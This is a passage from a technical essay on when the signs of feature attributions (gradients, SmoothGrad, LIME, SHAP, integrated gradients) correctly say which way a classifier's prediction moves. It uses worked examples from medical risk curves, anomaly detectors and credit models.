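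A feature can also change direction for one label but not another. *Non-linear associations between blood pressure and clinical outcomes in atrial fibrillation* (Shahmohamadi, Pina and colleagues, 2026) pooled studies of people with an irregular heart rhythm. The risk of death was lowest at a systolic pressure of 134 mmHg, where it was 8% lower than at 120, and at 100 it was 35% higher than at 120. The risk of bleeding inside the skull rose with pressure, and at 150 it was about twice as high as at 120. In a model that reproduced both curves, blood pressure could have a globally valid plus for bleeding, but for most pressures it would have no valid sign for death.

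Anomaly detectors often turn by design, since a value can be unusually low or unusually high. The common "three-sigma" rule, for example, flags anything more than three standard deviations from the mean in either direction. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ECOD*, instead use the share of the data that is at least as extreme as a given value. With one feature, their outlier score is the larger of two numbers:

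- −log of the share of data points at or below the value, which never rises as the value increases;
- −log of the share at or above the value, which never falls.

A point's score is the larger of two numbers, −log of the fraction of points at or below it and −log of the fraction at or above it. With 100 different data points, the third-lowest and the third-highest both score −log(0.03) ≈ 3.5, while points near the median score about 0.7. As the value increases, the first number only falls and the second only rises, so the score falls until about the median and then rises.

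A model's prediction can change direction several times as location changes. Liu and Hiabu (2026), in *Beyond Additive Decompositions*, fitted a model of California house prices built from products of one-feature curves. Its longitude curve has peaks near Los Angeles and San Francisco, and its latitude curve has one near the San Francisco Bay Area. Moving either east or west from the low point between the two longitude peaks eventually raises the predicted price. Agarwal and colleagues found sharp jumps at about the same two longitudes. These models predict prices instead of probabilities, but the comparisons work the same way.

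Liu and Hiabu also trained two tree-based models on the same data and plotted the average prediction against longitude and latitude. The curves looked largely monotone. The tree-based models capture location through combinations of the two coordinates, so averaging over one coordinate smooths out the effect of the other. A monotone average is therefore weak evidence that a model is monotone along individual lines.

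### Ways to keep a single sign

The definitions already let the sign vary from input to input, and for φ(x²) a minus at negative inputs and a plus at positive ones is locally faithful. This does not remove the contradiction, because at the single input −0.5, two values of the same feature require opposite signs. Someone could compute the sign at many values of x and reconstruct the whole pattern, but that would be a description of the curve, which is more than the single score a patient or applicant receives.

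A global claim about BMI doesn't need to cover values that no person could have. If the allowed range ends before the classifier changes direction, the condition holds and the sign is valid throughout that range. Restricting the range would help with some of the changes of direction in the intensive-care model, such as the drop in risk when bilirubin, a product of red blood cell breakdown, exceeds 50.

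Restricting a signed score to part of the feature's range doesn't help when the turn is in the middle of the data. Of the 1.97 million people in the never-smoker analysis, 53% had a BMI below 25 and 47% had a BMI of 25 or more. A range that stops before the turning point leaves out almost half of them, and one that starts after it leaves out more than half. Agarwal and colleagues give a similar example from a model of credit scores. The predicted score rises as a person uses more of their credit limit, up to about 10%, and then falls. Most of the data is at low usage, so a range limited to typical cases still includes the turn. The explanation also has to state the range, or a reader will assume that the sign holds outside it.

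**Measuring distance from normal.** If the anomaly detector's feature is the size of the deviation, |x|, a plus is globally valid. Someone at x = −0.5 can infer from it that moving closer to 0 lowers the probability, but they need to know which side of 0 they are on to tell whether to raise or lower x.

The replacement is exact only if the classifier treats equal distances on either side the same. The two-slope BMI model comes close, with a rate 1.52 times the minimum at 10 points below 25 and 1.46 times the minimum at 10 points above. A classifier that received only the distance couldn't distinguish between people at these two BMIs.

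Splitting BMI into two features, the shortfall below 25 and the excess above it, would preserve the difference, and risk would rise with each feature. But nobody can have both a shortfall and an excess. A person with a BMI of 20 has a shortfall of 5, and their excess cannot change while that shortfall stays fixed, so a global sign for the excess would be of no use to them.

The "normal" value also has to be right for the person. Bhaskaran and colleagues estimated that mortality was lowest at a BMI of 23 for people under 70 and 25 for older people. In *Nonlinear association of BMI with all-cause and cardiovascular mortality*, a meta-analysis of studies of people with type 2 diabetes, risk was lowest at a BMI of about 33. *Relationship between systolic blood pressure and mortality* reports that mortality among trauma patients began to climb as systolic pressure fell below 129 in those under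 65, but below 152 in those aged 75 and over.

If normal BMI is fixed at 25, a 50-year-old who goes from 24 to 25 gets closer to "normal" but further from the BMI with the lowest risk, so the classifier still changes direction. Letting the normal value depend on age solves this, but it changes what the sign for age means, because raising age while holding the distance from normal fixed now also changes the person's BMI.

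A single distance also can't fix a curve like sodium's, where risk rises with distance from the healthy range and then falls again.

Some researchers on ageing combine many biomarkers into one distance. *An objective metric of individual health and aging for population surveys* uses the Mahalanobis distance,

D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)),

where μ contains the average biomarker values of a reference population and Σ contains their variances and covariances. *Homeostatic dysregulation proceeds in parallel in multiple physiological systems* interprets a greater distance as greater dysregulation, and argues for a younger, healthier reference population. A model of illness could well be monotone in D. However, D doesn't identify which biomarker is abnormal, or in which direction.

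Moving one biomarker towards its average can even increase D. Suppose two biomarkers both have mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.8, and a person has values of 1 and 2. Lowering the first to 0 increases D from about 2.24 to 3.33. Raising it to 1.6 reduces D to 2, because high values of one biomarker usually accompany high values of the other. So the output of a model that is monotone in D still changes direction as any one biomarker increases, at a value that depends on the other biomarkers.

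**Accepting the majority direction.** If a sign describes what happens in most cases, it depends on which cases are counted. In the BMI model, a minus at 20 gives the right comparison for values from 15 to 30.5, or 44% of the range from 15 to 50. A plus is right for the other 56%, so the majority sign is plus, even though gaining a few points would lower the predicted risk. If the range ends at 40, the majority sign is minus, with 62%.

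Choosing the sign that applies to most people is no more stable. Most never-smokers in the study had a BMI below 25, where risk falls as BMI rises, so the majority sign is minus. That sign is locally wrong for almost everyone else, about 920,000 people. Among all participants in their fifties, including smokers, 62% had a BMI of 25 or more. If the turning point were the same for them, their majority sign would be plus.

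Effects can also cancel out when averaged, as in the simulation by Goldstein and colleagues. Liu and Hiabu found the same for an effect that changes direction. They simulated an outcome equal to x₁² · x₂ · (1 + x₃) plus noise, with independent features and an average of −1 for x₃. The average of 1 + x₃ is zero, so the average prediction doesn't change with x₁. All the models they fitted produced nearly flat average curves for x₁. But for a case with x₂ = −1 and x₃ = 0, the outcome without noise is −x₁², which rises until x₁ = 0 and then falls.

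Shahmohamadi and colleagues estimated the change in risk per 10 points of systolic pressure for other outcomes, but not for death from any cause, because that risk follows a U-shaped curve and a single slope would average its two sides.

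## Slopes at the input and slopes over a neighbourhood

As a formula, the gradient score of feature i is

gᵢ(x) = the limit of [C(x₋ᵢ, xᵢ + h) − C(x)] / h as h approaches 0.

For the anomaly detector φ(x²), the gradient score is 2x · φ′(x²), where φ′(z) = φ(z)(1 − φ(z)) is the slope of the logistic function. Since φ′ is always positive, the score has the same sign as x. It is about −0.25 at x = −0.5, 0 at x = 0, and about +0.25 at x = 0.5.

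### What a slope guarantees

Potyka and colleagues prove in Proposition 1 that gradient scores are locally qualitatively faithful to every differentiable classifier. If gᵢ(x) is positive, the ratio in the definition of the derivative approaches a positive number as h shrinks, so the ratio is also positive within some distance ε of the input. Its numerator then has the same sign as h, so raising the feature raises the probability and lowering it lowers the probability. The argument for a negative score is the same with the signs reversed, and Definition 1 requires nothing of a feature whose score is zero.

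The proof shows that ε exists but not how large it is, and the size of the slope doesn't indicate this either. For φ(x²), the slope at 3 is only about 0.0007, yet its plus sign is valid for changes of up to 6. The slope at 0.5 is about 0.25, but its plus sign is valid only for changes of up to 1.

By Proposition 2, gradient scores are globally faithful if the classifier is also monotone. Suppose again that the slope at xᵢ is positive, and take any higher value v. By Proposition 1, some value y between xᵢ and v gives a strictly higher probability than xᵢ. Since the classifier is monotone, its probability therefore never falls as this feature increases. So C at v is at least C at y, which is greater than C at xᵢ. The same reasoning works for lower values and for negative slopes.

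This proof depends only on behaviour along one line, so it covers more than monotone classifiers. For φ(x₁ · x₂), the gradient score of x₁ is x₂ · φ′(x₁ · x₂). This score has the same sign as x₂, which is the globally faithful sign.

### A zero slope on a rising curve

Other methods can also be locally faithful, but Proposition 3 shows that whenever one gives a feature a nonzero score, the gradient score has the same sign or is zero. If the score is positive, local faithfulness makes the ratio in the definition of gᵢ positive for every small enough h, and a limit of positive numbers can't be negative.

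However, the slope at the input can be zero. The classifier φ(x³) has slope 3x² · φ′(x³), which is 0 at x = 0, but its probability rises strictly over the whole range, from 0.27 at −1 to 0.5 at 0 and 0.73 at 1. A plus at 0 is therefore valid at every distance, even though the gradient score there is zero.

The proof of Proposition 3 shows only that a locally faithful method cannot give a feature the opposite sign to its gradient. Potyka and colleagues summarise the proposition as requiring every such method to be qualitatively equivalent to the gradient, which is too strong. A faithful method can give a feature a positive score where the gradient is zero, and a method that scores every feature zero is also faithful.

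The same classifier is a counterexample to their remark that gradient scores are globally strongly faithful whenever the classifier is strictly monotone. The gradient of φ(x³) is zero at 0, and a zero score there is strongly faithful only if the probability stays at 0.5 nearby. It doesn't, because φ(x³) is strictly increasing. A method that always gives a positive score would be strongly faithful here, so the gradient doesn't offer the strongest guarantee available. The remark becomes true if we also require a nonzero slope wherever the feature has an effect. Logistic regression meets this requirement, because its slope is the feature's coefficient times φ′(z).

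I don't expect many inputs to fall exactly where the slope is zero, since a strictly monotone curve can't have zero slope over a whole interval.

 A reader who sees the zero, however, can't distinguish φ(x³) from φ(x²), which changes direction at 0.

### Sizes as well as signs

For the sizes of scores, Potyka and colleagues make their requirement exact. Let h = (h₁, …, hₖ) list the changes to the features, and let ‖h‖ be the length of that vector. Scores s are *locally quantitatively faithful* if

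C(x + h) = C(x) + h₁s₁(x) + … + hₖsₖ(x) + e(h),

where the error e(h) shrinks faster than the change itself, so that e(h)/‖h‖ approaches 0. Without the words "faster than", the condition would be empty. For a continuous classifier, any scores at all make the error vanish as the changes shrink.

Proposition 4 states that only gradient scores pass the test. If scores s also pass, changing feature i alone by a small amount t and subtracting one equation from the other gives t(gᵢ − sᵢ) = e_s − e_g, where e_s and e_g are the two errors. After division by t, the left side is constant and the right side approaches 0 as t does, so gᵢ = sᵢ. The result is only as persuasive as the test's condition, which is nearly the textbook definition of a derivative. The condition is also stricter than the stated aim that scores be proportional to effects, since doubling every gradient score would keep the scores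 proportional but make them fail.

According to Proposition 5, the ratio e_g(h)/e_s(h) approaches 0 for any other scores s, so the gradient's error becomes negligible by comparison. This is true with one feature and false with several. The two errors are related by

e_s(h) = e_g(h) + h₁(g₁ − s₁) + … + hₖ(gₖ − sₖ).

When h is orthogonal to the vector g − s, the added terms cancel and the errors are equal. For example, both gradient scores of φ(x₁ + x₂) at (0, 0) are 0.25. Suppose another method gives 0.35 and 0.15. If both features rise by 0.5, both methods predict an increase of 0.25. The probability actually rises by about 0.231, so both are off by about 0.019. The ratio of the errors is 1 whenever both features change by the same amount, however small.

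The mistake in the proof is to infer that e_s(h)/‖h‖ stays away from 0 in every direction because it doesn't approach 0 overall. A weaker claim is still true. The gradient's error divided by the error of s approaches 0 along any fixed direction that isn't orthogonal to g − s, and so does the ratio of their largest errors within a shrinking distance of the input. The gradient is therefore the best linear approximation very close to the input, but it can be very inaccurate further away. For φ(x²), the gradient line at x = −0.5 predicts a probability of about 0.19 at x = 1, where the true value is 0.73.

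### Averages over a neighbourhood

LIME and SmoothGrad replace the slope at a point with a slope for a region. LIME's linear model g minimises

the average of π(x, a) · [C(a) − g(a)]² over altered copies a of the input, plus a penalty Ω(g).

The weight π(x, a) is larger for closer copies, and the penalty favours simple models. SmoothGrad draws copies from a normal distribution centred on the input, with standard deviation σ, and averages the gradient over them. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) averages this way, with σ between 5% and 20% of the input range and about 50 copies.

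*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) studies a version of LIME that draws its copies from the same normal distribution as SmoothGrad, weights them equally and has no penalty. With enough copies, its scores equal SmoothGrad's. For one feature, both scores are the covariance of a and C(a) divided by σ². LIME's score has this form because it is the slope of a fitted line. SmoothGrad's score is the average of C′(a) under a normal distribution, which integration by parts turns into the same expression.

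Widening the neighbourhood can reverse the sign. Consider a classifier whose log-odds (the number that goes into the logistic function) are x³ − 3x. They rise until x = −1, fall until x = 1 and then rise again. At x = 0 the slope is −3, and the minus is valid for changes of up to √3 ≈ 1.73. Fitting a line by least squares to all values between −r and r gives

(∫ x(x³ − 3x) dx) / (∫ x² dx) = 3r²/5 − 3,

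which turns positive once r exceeds √5 ≈ 2.24. SmoothGrad averages the slope 3a² − 3, and since the average of a² is σ², its score is 3σ² − 3. This turns positive once σ exceeds 1.

| Neighbourhood of x = 0 | Score for the log-odds |
|---|---|
| The input alone | −3 |
| Line fitted over [−1, 1] | −2.4 |
| Line fitted over [−2, 2] | −0.6 |
| Line fitted over [−3, 3] | +2.4 |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.5 | −2.25 |
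| SmoothGrad, σ = 1 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 2 | +9 |

SmoothGrad's score can be positive even when a minus is right for most of the neighbourhood. At σ = 1.2, the score is +1.32, yet about 85% of the copies lie within 1.73 of the input, where a minus gives the right comparison. The few distant copies have slopes steep enough to outweigh the rest.

The gradient has the same sign for the log-odds as for the probability, because the logistic function always rises. A slope averaged over a neighbourhood can have different signs on the two scales. The logistic function flattens the steep outer parts of the cubic, so for the probability the average changes sign at about r = 2.3 for the fitted line and σ = 1.3 for SmoothGrad.

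*Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes SmoothGrad's signed average as the exact gradient of a blurred model, whose output at x is the original model's average output around x. For the cubic, the blurred log-odds are x³ + (3σ² − 3)x, which rise everywhere when σ is 1 or more. SmoothGrad's positive score at σ = 2 is therefore globally faithful to the blurred model but has the wrong sign locally for the original model.

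### What LIME's sign means in practice

Versions of LIME alter the input in different ways, which changes what the sign of an attribution means. The version above estimates a slope. The standard software for tabular data instead sorts each feature into bins, four by default, and fits a linear model whose inputs indicate whether each feature of an altered copy falls into the same bin as in the original input.

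Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, worked out the scores exactly for a large number of copies. If the model is linear, a feature's score is its coefficient times the average difference between the mean of the input's bin and the means of the other bins. Suppose the income bins have means of 20, 40, 60 and 80 thousand dollars, and income has a coefficient of 0.04. An applicant in the second bin gets a score of 0.04 × (20 − 20 − 40)/3 ≈ −0.53. The score is negative because the bin's mean is below the average of the other bins' means, even though more income always raises the model's output.

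With an odd number of evenly spaced bins, an applicant in the middle bin gets a score of zero, whatever the coefficient. Garreau and von Luxburg brought every score close to zero for a linear model with ten features by changing the number of bins from four to five.

They also found that all inputs in the same combination of bins get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise. For φ(x²), a bin from −1 to 1 would give −0.5 and 0.5 the same score, so any nonzero score would have the wrong sign at one of them.

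The scores also depend on the bandwidth, which controls how quickly the weights fall with distance. In the binned version, all the scores go to zero as the bandwidth shrinks to zero, and they settle at fixed values as it grows. In between, a score can change sign, as happened for one feature of a model that Garreau and von Luxburg trained on wine data. They recommend a large bandwidth, partly to avoid such changes. In their earlier paper, *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), they found that the scores roughly followed the partial derivatives of a nonlinear model when the bandwidth was not too large, but that an unlucky choice of bandwidth could erase an important feature from the explanation.

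In tests by *OptiLIME* (2020), wider neighbourhoods gave more stable scores but less accurate linear fits. *BayLIME* (2020) reports no effective way to find the best width. In the cubic example, the fitted slope has the same sign for every r above 2.24, but that sign is the opposite of the slope's sign at the input. This suggests that stability is a poor criterion for choosing the width.

### No line fits every neighbourhood

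*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows that eight methods, including gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, approximate the model with a linear one. The methods differ in the neighbourhood they use and in how they measure the approximation error. The paper's version of LIME alters the input by setting some features to zero. For a linear model, this gives each feature its coefficient times its value, whereas the gradient gives the coefficient alone. A feature with coefficient 3 and value −2 therefore gets −6 from LIME and +3 from the gradient.

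Their no-free-lunch theorem limits how well a simple model can fit. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any model of the chosen simple kind can achieve over the whole domain. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, its largest error in some other neighbourhood is at least d. To prove this, they use the straight line from the explained input to the input where the explanation is most wrong as the new neighbourhood. The largest error on this line is the explanation's largest error anywhere, which can't be smaller than d.

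For the log-odds x³ − 3x on [−3, 3], the line with the smallest maximum error is 3.75x, which is off by at most 6.75. By the theorem, every line is off by at least that much somewhere in the interval. The gradient line at 0, −3x, is nearly exact close to 0 but off by 27 at x = 3.

A feature's effect can have the same sign everywhere even when d is positive. In logistic regression, d is positive over a wide range because no straight line fits the probability curve, but the sign of each coefficient is correct for every input.

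Han and colleagues tested the theory on life-expectancy data from the World Health Organization and on applications for home equity loans, explaining 100 predictions for each model. When the model was linear, gradients and SmoothGrad recovered its coefficients, but LIME did not. In another test, they altered the features that each method ranked as least important in a neural network and measured the absolute change in the prediction. LIME and similar methods did best when they set the features to zero, while gradients and SmoothGrad did best when they added random noise. Because the test ignored the direction of the change, it didn't check whether the attributions had the right signs.

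For continuous data, the paper recommends methods that add continuous noise, such as SmoothGrad. It also recommends plain gradients, which are the limit of very small noise. The user must still choose the width of the neighbourhood.

### How smoothing changes gradient signs

Smoothing can also correct a sign that is valid only over a tiny range. Suppose the log-odds are x + 0.05 sin(100x), a rising line with small ripples. The slope is 1 + 5 cos(100x), which is −4 at x ≈ 0.031. The negative sign is correct for changes of up to about 0.026, but the positive sign is correct for all larger changes. SmoothGrad's score at this input is 1 − 5 exp(−(100σ)²/2), which turns positive once σ exceeds about 0.018.

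Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, explain this in terms of frequencies. A model's output can be written as a sum of waves, and taking the slope multiplies each wave by its frequency. Here the ripples are only 0.05 high but contribute up to 5 to the slope. Smoothing does the opposite, suppressing rapid waves first. A smoothed gradient therefore mostly reflects a band of frequencies, and the width of the noise determines which band.

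The paper also proves that the sign of an averaged gradient can depend on how far the average extends. The proof uses a single wave and an average along a line towards a baseline, as in integrated gradients, but the paper notes that other kinds of noise can have the same effect. It concludes that a negative sign need not mean a negative contribution, and recommends averaging squared gradients instead. On a test that removes the highest-ranked pixels first from ImageNet photographs, this improved SmoothGrad's score from 0.179 to 0.157 (lower is better). Squaring may well improve a ranking of pixels, but it discards the sign, so it can't show which way the prediction would move.

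*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a method that ignores the sign of the gradient at each step along a path but keeps a sign in the final score. For every network in the study, restoring the sign at each step made the explanations less stable and made them less faithful on tests that remove pixels. But it also made the highlighted areas match the objects in the pictures better.

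### Where the gradient says little

For a decision tree, the gradient is zero at almost every input, so SmoothGrad, which averages gradients, also gives zero. The slope of a fitted line does reflect the tree's jumps. Suppose a tree predicts a repayment probability of 0.3 for incomes below 50 thousand dollars and 0.7 above. For an applicant who earns 48 thousand, a line fitted to normally distributed copies with σ = 5 thousand has a slope of about 0.03 per thousand dollars. The two methods disagree even with unlimited copies. Agarwal and colleagues state their equivalence theorem for any function, but the integration by parts in the proof fails if the function has jumps.

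Fitted lines can also fail on tree models. Gaudel and colleagues (2022) found in *s-LIME* that LIME without bins gave only zero scores for a random forest when the width was 0.1 (the default is 0.75). With bins, LIME can instead give a feature a high score where the model's output is flat. Garreau and von Luxburg trained a tree on two features to predict a bump in one region, and LIME gave the first feature a high score at inputs far from the bump. These inputs shared a bin with the bump along that feature, and the software weights each sample by how many of its features fall into different bins from the input's, not by how far away those bins are.

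A kink is a point where the slope changes abruptly, as at an income of 50 in the bank model with a flat stretch. The slope is positive to the left of that point and zero to the right, so the gradient doesn't exist there. Many neural networks have many kinks because they use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Inputs rarely land exactly on a kink, but when they do, software can return a misleading number. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so its slope is 1 everywhere, but common software takes ReLU's slope at 0 to be 0 and so computes a slope of 0 for the whole expression at that point.

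Saturation means that the output has levelled off. *GrAInS* (2025) lists it, along with instability, as a weakness of plain gradients. If the logistic function causes it, the score still has the right sign but may be too small for the computer to distinguish from zero. Taking the gradient of the log-odds avoids this. If the model itself levels off, no method can satisfy both Definition 1 and the Sensitivity property of Sundararajan and colleagues. They use the example 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises to 1 at x = 1 and then stays there. At x = 2 the gradient is zero. Sensitivity requires a nonzero score there because the output differs from its value at the baseline, x = 0, but Definition 1 requires a score of zero because small changes have no effect.

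The kinks in a deep ReLU network divide the inputs into regions. The log-odds are linear within each region, and the gradient can change sign at a boundary. If the regions are tiny, a sign may hold only over a tiny range. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) notes that the gradient can change erratically between images that look the same to a person and get the same classification. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025) cites measurements in which gradients get noisier as networks get deeper.

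### Whose instability is it?

Potyka and colleagues defend unstable gradients. They argue that researchers have mostly seen the instability with words and pixels, where neighbouring inputs differ by discrete steps, and that neural networks can respond abruptly to such steps. When a network does, they argue, a faithful explanation should change abruptly too, because it should show what the model does rather than what the user expects. On this view, we should require scores to be stable only when the model is.

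One argument for smoothing is that the slope at a single point may reflect a ripple too small to matter. Agarwal and colleagues argue that the average slope nearby is more meaningful when the slope fluctuates sharply. They also derive a bound on how quickly SmoothGrad's scores can change as the input moves. Their bound, the model's steepest slope divided by 2σ, is slightly too low. For the function |x| with σ = 1, moving the input from 0 to 0.1 changes SmoothGrad's score by about 0.08, but the bound allows only 0.05. A bound of about 0.8 times the steepest slope divided by σ does hold, so they are still right that the scores can't change quickly. But stability alone is not evidence of faithfulness, since a method that gives every input the same scores is perfectly stable.

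Experiments by Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, support the view that the instability is a property of the model. They trained image classifiers that differed only in whether their units had ReLU's sharp corner or a rounded one, and measured how grainy the gradient pictures were. On one dataset, rounding the corners reduced the graininess from 0.390 to 0.202 on their scale without smoothing the explanations. Smoothing the ReLU network's explanations reduced it only to 0.286. Depth made little difference in their tests, in contrast to the measurements in which gradient noise grew with depth.

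The paper measures lost faithfulness by the change in graininess that smoothing causes, which it calls the "explanation gap". For SmoothGrad, the gap was 0.104 on the ReLU network and 0.005 on the rounded one. This measure can't detect wrong signs, because reversing every sign in a gradient picture leaves its graininess unchanged.

Potyka and colleagues seem right that an unstable gradient can accurately describe the model, but discrete data are not the only cause of instability. The rippled line has a continuous input, and its gradient changes sign every few hundredths of a unit. Under Definition 1, the gradient's negative sign at 0.031 is faithful and SmoothGrad's positive sign is not. But if a laboratory can measure the feature only to the nearest 0.1, the negative sign applies only to changes too small for the laboratory to detect.

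## What the signs of SHAP and integrated gradients say

A gradient score depends only on the input and its immediate surroundings. SHAP and integrated gradients also need a baseline, because they divide the difference between the prediction and a baseline prediction among the features. A feature's score can therefore be its correct share of that difference and still have the opposite sign to the feature's slope.

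### The three formulas

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a group's earnings among its members. In an attribution the members are the features, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in the set S are "present". With k features, the score of feature i is

sᵢ = the sum, over all sets S without i, of [|S|! (k − |S| − 1)! / k!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

The first bracket is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before feature i. The second is the change in output when i is added to S. The score is therefore the average of this change over all orderings.

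Sundararajan and Najmi show that methods based on this formula can disagree widely, because they fill in the absent features differently. Baseline Shapley takes them from a single baseline input x′:

v(S) = C(x_S; x′ for all other features).

SHAP, as Lundberg and Lee defined it, uses an expected output given the present features:

v(S) = E[C(X) | X_S = x_S].

This conditional expectation is hard to compute. The popular KernelSHAP software instead takes the values of absent features from a set of background inputs, regardless of the values of the present features (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020, *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*). Its scores estimate the average Baseline Shapley score over those inputs. Below, "SHAP" means this version, and "conditional SHAP" means the original definition.

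Integrated gradients follows the straight line from the baseline to the input:

sᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ (∂C/∂xᵢ)(x′ + t(x − x′)) dt.

The bank's applicant earns 40 and owes 10, with a repayment probability of 0.5. The baseline applicant earns 60 and owes 20, with a probability of about 0.45. Switching from the baseline's income to the applicant's changes the probability by −0.181 if debt is 20 and by −0.190 if debt is 10. The Baseline Shapley score for income is the average of these two changes, about −0.19. The same calculation gives debt about +0.24. Integrated gradients gives −0.20 for income and +0.25 for debt. Under Definition 1, both methods give both features the wrong sign, because more income always raises this bank's probability and more debt always lowers it.

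Each pair of scores sums to 0.05, the difference between the two applicants' probabilities. This property is called completeness. Baseline Shapley satisfies it because the changes in every feature ordering sum to the difference between the baseline prediction and the actual one. Integrated gradients satisfies it by the fundamental theorem of calculus. For SHAP, the average background prediction replaces the baseline prediction.

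### One feature

If a classifier has only one feature, completeness leaves no freedom, because the single score has to equal C(x) − C(x′). For the anomaly detector φ(x²) at the input −0.5, the gradient is −0.246. The scores depend on the baseline:

| Baseline | Score at −0.5 | Score divided by (−0.5 − baseline) |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.169 | −0.338 |
| 0 | +0.062 | −0.124 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.169 | +0.113 |

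The score is positive whenever the baseline is closer to 0 than the input is, because the prediction is then higher at the input than at the baseline. Its sign does not depend on whether the probability rises or falls at −0.5.

Dividing the score by the input's signed distance from the baseline gives the slope of a *secant*, the straight line through two points of the curve. This corrects the sign when the baseline is 0, but makes a correct sign wrong when the baseline is 1. The curve slopes down at −0.5, and the secant does too only if the baseline is below 0.5. Division can therefore still give the wrong sign when the classifier changes direction between the input and the baseline.

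Using many baselines doesn't help either. The inputs −0.5 and 0.5 have the same probability, so they get the same score from any baseline or background data. If the background is spread evenly between −1 and 1, both get −0.018. As with LIME's bins, any nonzero score is wrong at one of the two.

The conflict can also arise for classifiers that never change direction. Suppose a continuous classifier has one feature, and the feature's score, measured from a fixed baseline, is complete and locally faithful. If an input below the baseline has a higher probability than the baseline, its score is positive, so the probability must be rising there. As the feature increases toward the baseline, the score stays positive and the probability keeps rising, so it can't return to the baseline's probability, as it must when the feature reaches the baseline. An input with a lower probability leads to the same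 contradiction with the directions reversed. The classifier must therefore be constant below the baseline. A monotone classifier avoids this problem if the baseline is at the bottom of the feature's range, but not if it is in the middle of the data.

In an example from Kumar and colleagues, the output is 2 − (x − 1)², and x follows a standard normal distribution, so the average output is 0. Someone with x = 1 has the maximum output, 2, and a SHAP score of +2. They might take the plus sign as a reason to raise x, but any change to x would lower the output.

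This can also happen with two features. In *φ-Table*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) consider the output a(x₁² − 1) + c·x₂, where the features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and x₁ is distributed symmetrically around 0. SHAP gives x₁ a score of a(x₁² − 1). If a is positive, the score is +3a at both −2 and 2, though the output falls as x₁ increases at −2 and rises at 2. Analysts often rank features by their average absolute SHAP score. When a is large enough, x₁ ranks first, even though the best linear fit to the output has a slope of zero in x₁.

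### A rule for monotone classifiers

For a monotone classifier and a single baseline, the sign does have a simple meaning. Let d be +1 if the probability never falls as feature i increases, and −1 if it never rises. The Baseline Shapley and integrated gradients scores of feature i are then either zero or have the sign of

d · (xᵢ − x′ᵢ).

For Baseline Shapley, each difference v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) is the probability at xᵢ minus the probability at x′ᵢ, with all other features held fixed. Because the classifier is monotone, none of these differences can have the opposite sign to d · (xᵢ − x′ᵢ). The Shapley value averages them with positive weights, so it can't either. Integrated gradients multiplies xᵢ − x′ᵢ by the average slope along the path. The slope is always zero or has the sign of d, so this attribution can't have the opposite sign to d · (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) either.

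The rule can also catch calculation errors. Sundararajan and Najmi compare the two methods on min(x₁, x₂) at (5, 1) with baseline (0, 0), and report Baseline Shapley scores of 2.5 and −1.5. The negative score can't be right, because x₂ is above its baseline and the minimum never falls when x₂ rises. The Baseline Shapley formula gives 0.5 to each feature, while integrated gradients gives 0 to x₁ and 1 to x₂. The positive Shapley score for x₁ is not locally faithful, because the minimum stays at 1 when x₁ moves slightly away from 5.

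Integrated gradients can also miss an effect. The classifier φ((x₁ − x₂)³) is strictly increasing in x₁ and strictly decreasing in x₂. From baseline (0, 0) to input (1, 1), the straight path runs along x₁ = x₂, where both partial derivatives are zero, so both features get a score of zero. Baseline Shapley also evaluates the classifier off this path, at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and gives the features scores of +0.23 and −0.23.

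For a monotone classifier with one baseline, dividing feature i's score by xᵢ − x′ᵢ cancels that factor and leaves the sign of d, unless the score is zero. *From Abstract to Actionable* (Xu, Chau and Burden, 2025) builds a method on this idea, using a similar case as the baseline. In its example from a model of house prices, a home has 430 square feet less than a comparable one, and floor area gets a score of about −$27,000. Dividing gives about +$63 per square foot. The home's traffic noise is 2 levels lower and gets a score of +$38,000, which gives −$19,000 per level. Swapping the two homes reverses the signs of both scores but leaves the divided values unchanged.

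Xu and colleagues also counted how often the divided scores had the sign people would expect, such as positive for floor area. On all three features they checked, their pairwise method did better than versions of SHAP that use averages over data. However, this tests the explanation and the model together. If the model had learnt that larger homes are cheaper in some area, a faithful score would count as a failure.

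### Where the rule stops

With several baselines, a feature's value can be above some and below others, so the SHAP score averages positive and negative numbers. Suppose the bank's background data contain one person who earns 20 and one who earns 200, both with a debt of 10. An applicant with the same debt earns 100, which is below the mean income of 110. On the log-odds, the applicant's SHAP score for income is 0.04 × (100 − 110) = −0.4. On the probability, it is 0.917 minus the average of 0.310 and 0.998, or about +0.26. The score's sign depends on the scale, even though the model is strictly increasing in income on both. Dividing the probability score by the applicant's distance from the mean income, −10, gives −0.026, which has the wrong sign. Dividing the score from each baseline by the distance from that baseline before averaging gives a positive result, because each ratio is positive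 when the model is increasing.

The rule also requires the direction of a feature's effect to be the same at all values of the other features. Consider the product x₁ · x₂ at the input (1, 1) with baseline (0, −3). A plus for x₁ is globally faithful here, because x₂ is positive. But both methods give x₁ a score of −1, although it is above its baseline. Baseline Shapley averages a gain of 1 when x₂ is 1 and a loss of 3 when x₂ is −3. For integrated gradients, x₂ is negative along three quarters of the path.

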